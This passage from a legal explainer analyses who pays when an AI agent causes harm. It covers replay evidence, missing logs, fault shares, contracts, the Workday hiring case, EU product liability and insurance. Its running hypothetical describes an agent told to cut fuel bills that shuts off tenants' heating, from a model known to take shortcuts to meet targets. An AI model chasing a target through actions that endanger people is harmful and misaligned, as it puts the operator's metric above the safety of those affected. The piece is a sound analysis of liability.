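The 90% figure also depends on the manager refusing every bad request. If the manager catches only 60%, as in the earlier example, the approval step stops about 22 of the 40 shutdowns, or 54%, and the tenant barely succeeds. If the manager catches half, the step stops 18, or 45%, and the claim fails. A company whose managers approve everything without reading could therefore argue that an approval step would have been useless. The tenant should reply that the company also had a duty to give its managers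 the time and information to review requests properly.

Replays have other weaknesses. The developer may have withdrawn the model, and a newer one is poor evidence of what the old one would have done. The result also depends on where the replay starts. If the expert starts it just after the agent has decided on the shutdown, nearly every run will end in one, so the two sides should agree on the setup. The tenant may also need a court order to get access to the agent. For the café that lost $1,800, the expert could easily cost more than the claim is worth. The IMDA group suggested simpler and faster procedures for such disputes.

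### When the evidence is missing

Courts can draw inferences against a party whose conduct has left a gap in the evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a shipping company should have measured the noise on its vessels but had not. The English Court of Appeal held that the company could not benefit from the missing measurements in a claim over a crew member's hearing loss. A court could apply the same reasoning to a deployer that should have kept logs but did not.

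American courts can punish a party that destroys records after it should have expected a lawsuit. In federal court, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A company that never kept a log has not destroyed one, so the tenant might have to argue that not keeping one was careless.

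Another gap arises when several careless parties contribute to one harm and none of them was essential to it. English law may then accept proof that each made a "material contribution" to the damage. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's example of two plants, one run by an AI system, that carelessly release equal amounts of waste and together push a river's pollution over a threshold. The problem is clearer with three plants, any two of which would have been enough. The river would still have been polluted if any one plant had released nothing, so under the "but for" test alone all three operators would escape liability. The same could happen if three landlords' agents flooded a repair firm's booking system with requests and any two would have crashed it.

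This rule does not help when a single party caused the harm and nobody knows which. In *Fairchild*, workers had breathed asbestos dust while working for several employers, and nobody could show scientifically which exposure had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Mills & Reeve report that the taskforce sees no reason why courts could not extend this approach to AI. Courts would probably be reluctant to extend it to cases where the cause is unknown only because a company lost its logs, since better records would not have identified the exposure responsible in *Fairchild*.

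A court can also shift the burden of proof. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a companion, and one of them hit him in the eye. The Supreme Court of California made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. The IMDA group discussed presumptions for AI cases and duties to keep records. A proposed EU directive on AI liability would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output, but the EU dropped it.

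### Records to keep

A&O Shearman list record-keeping among the practical safeguards against AI disputes. The property company should keep:

- the version of the model and the agent's instructions, settings and permissions on each date, so that an expert can restore the agent;
- each consequential action, with its time, the information behind it and the tool's response;
- independent readings, such as apartment temperatures and bank statements;
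- each approval request as the manager saw it, with the answer and how long the manager took;
- all test results, including the failures;
- complaints and incidents, and what the company did about them;
- the supplier's warnings, notices of updates and contracts.

The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but that may not be long enough, because an injured person in many American states has two or three years to sue. Tenants' messages contain private information, so the company could keep records of consequential actions for longer than it keeps routine conversations.

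These records may help the tenant, which may worry some managers, but the company also needs them to prove that someone else was partly at fault. If it cannot show that the system provider changed the model a week before the shutdown, it will struggle to make the provider pay a share of the loss.

### How courts divide the loss

Most American states use comparative fault, under which the jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault, and a claimant's own percentage reduces its damages. Suppose the repair firm proves that the property company owed it a duty and that the cancelled jobs cost it $8,000. If the jury puts 25% of the fault on the firm for letting one password cancel every customer's jobs, the firm recovers $6,000. In many states, a claimant whose share reaches about half recovers nothing, and in a few, so does a claimant who was careless at all.

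English courts can reduce damages in a similar way. Mishcon de Reya give the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI system's route despite knowing it leads through serious hazards that another route would avoid. Mills & Reeve say consumers are less likely than businesses to lose damages for relying on AI. The IMDA group also asked whether a business should guard specifically against agents that use its systems. A booking firm, for example, has more reason to do so as agents become common.

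Contribution allows a defendant that has paid more than its share to claim the excess from others responsible for the same harm. It matters most where the victim can collect the full sum from any one of them, as in England and some American states. The tenant could there recover everything from the property company, which would have to pursue the system provider for its share and bear that share itself if the provider was bankrupt. In other states, each defendant owes only its own percentage, so the tenant bears the risk that the provider can't pay.

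Control over the part that failed is a useful guide to dividing the loss. The deployer controls the agent's permissions and supervision, the system provider controls the agent's built-in restrictions, and the developer controls the model's basic behavior. A user may control only the wording of a request. A tool supplier may owe nothing if its tool correctly carried out a bad command, unless the supplier should have built in a safeguard.

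Control can be a misleading guide if a court defines it too broadly. A developer could in theory have trained its model to avoid almost any mistake, but the developer does not know that someone in apartment 12 has weak lungs. A court should also consider what each company knew and how easily it could have prevented the harm. If the developer warned the system provider that the model took shortcuts, and the provider kept this from its customers, the provider should bear more of the loss.

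### What contracts can settle

The companies can agree on a different division in advance. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin write that contracts will be the most important legal framework for AI liability in most commercial settings. A contract can cap what the system provider pays, make one party cover claims against another, assign the duty to fix a fault, or limit a claim for contribution.

These terms do not reduce the rights of people who never agreed to them. If the system provider was careless and owed the tenant a duty, a cap in its contract with the property company does not limit what it must pay the tenant. But the contract may also require the property company to reimburse the provider for such claims, in which case the tenant is still paid in full and the property company bears the loss.

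A deployer can therefore owe its customers more than it can recover from its supplier. Suppose the provider's terms cap its liability at a year's fees, or $24,000, and state that the agent may act unexpectedly. The property company can't count on passing those terms on to its tenants, because courts often refuse to enforce lease terms that excuse a landlord from liability for injuries caused by its carelessness. In Singapore and England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence, and lets them exclude liability for other losses caused by negligence only if the exclusion is reasonable.

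The IMDA group worried that if every company in the chain relied on disclaimers, consumers would bear all the risk. It thought warnings should describe an agent's abilities and limits in language that users understand. A deployer can act on a specific warning, such as "do not let this agent control heating unattended", while a general statement that agents are unpredictable mostly shifts the loss to someone else.

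The deployer may also be bound by bad deals that its agent makes. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a technical fault led trading software to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine, which operated the exchange, argued that the trades were a mistake, but a Singapore court held that they were binding. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, though one judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have seen the price as an obvious error. The software followed fixed rules, and IMDA considers it an open question how courts would treat an AI agent's contracts. Until courts decide, the property company should not assume that it can cancel the order if its agent buys 400 boilers instead of four.

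### When the supplier is its customers' agent

Victims may be able to sue the supplier directly. Workday sells software that employers use to process and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using the software and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which suggests that no person had read the application. Workday replied that it was only a software vendor.

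Judge Lin (2024) allowed part of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* to continue. Federal discrimination laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, using "agent" in its legal sense. If employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting applicants, Workday could be liable as their agent. Lin thought it made no difference whether software or a person read the resumes.

Lin was concerned that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination if a vendor secretly designed its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool would not have discriminated intentionally, because they did not know about the design, and the vendor would not be liable if the law did not cover it. Mobley had not alleged that Workday itself intended to discriminate, so only the claims about the tools' discriminatory effects survived.

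The decision depends on the wording of discrimination laws, and Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so it does not make every software supplier its customers' agent. The employers still cannot avoid liability by delegating their hiring. The tenant could not use the decision against the system provider, because no similar law covers a landlord's heating.

In June 2026 Lin let claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law proceed because the company allegedly designs and runs its tools in the state, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on age discrimination, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring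 Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10 Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group, with a hearing due on March 9, 2027.

Workday's latest arguments are largely about causation. It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the case. It also says applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This resembles a replay with the feature turned off, but the comparison is weak without rejection rates. Most job applications fail, so both groups would include many rejections even if the feature had kept some people from getting an interview.

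### Claims under the EU's product rules

In the EU, a victim may be able to recover damages from a supplier without proving carelessness. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and, according to IMDA, covers AI systems that suppliers put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. The victim has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect if the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

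The directive makes both the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of a defective component liable, which could cover the system provider and the developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from its importer or authorized representative, and sometimes from the company that stored and shipped the product. Distributors and some online marketplaces can be liable if they fail to identify a responsible company in the EU.

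A deployer is not liable under the directive merely for using a defective agent, but it can become liable as a manufacturer if it sells the agent under its own name or substantially modifies it outside the original maker's control. A landlord that rewrites its agent to operate boilers, for example, could become liable for making such a modification.

If the property company's buildings were in Germany, the tenant could sue the system provider for the illness, and the provider's contract with the company could not exclude that claim. Neither the repair firm nor the property company could use the directive to claim for its own losses, because only individuals can claim under it and it does not cover purely financial losses. If the property company has already paid the tenant, it has to recover the money from its supplier through national contribution rules or its contract with them. The tenant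 would probably have no equivalent claim in England, where the taskforce thinks the strict liability rules do not cover pure software, as Mills & Reeve explain.

### Whether insurance will pay

Some insurance policies cover harm by AI, and others exclude it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest clause excludes injury and property damage, and would probably apply to an agent built on a language model. The startup Armilla has sold policies since 2025, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than expected.

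The property company therefore cannot assume either way whether its ordinary policy covers the tenant's illness. It should ask the insurer in writing about injuries, other people's financial losses, and unauthorized access to computer systems, since these may fall under different policies. It should ask again at each renewal, when the insurer can add an exclusion.

### A possible division for the property company

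Suppose the tenant's damages are $200,000. The managers had told the agent to cut fuel bills, left it able to shut down boilers and installed no temperature alerts. The system provider marketed the agent to landlords but set no minimum temperature. The developer knew that its model took shortcuts to meet targets and mentioned this only briefly in a technical document. A court might divide the fault like this:

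| Party | Share | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property company | 60% | $120,000 | It set the target, allowed shutdowns and had nobody watching |
| System provider | 30% | $60,000 | It could easily have built in a minimum temperature for every landlord |
| Developer | 10% | $20,000 | It knew of the tendency and gave a poor warning, but did not know about the boilers |
| Tool supplier | 0% | $0 | Its link did what the agent told it to do |
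| Tenant | 0% | $0 | The tenant reported the cold and could do little else |

The percentages are invented, and different facts would change them. If the provider's manual had warned landlords not to let the agent shut down boilers, the company might bear 80% and the provider 10%. If the developer had hidden the problem, its share would be much larger.

The company may also bear a larger share of the loss than its share of the fault. If the tenant collects all $200,000 from the company, the company can seek $20,000 from the developer, but its contract with the provider limits it to recovering $24,000 of the provider's $60,000 share. The company then bears $156,000, or 78% of the loss, although it was only 60% at fault.
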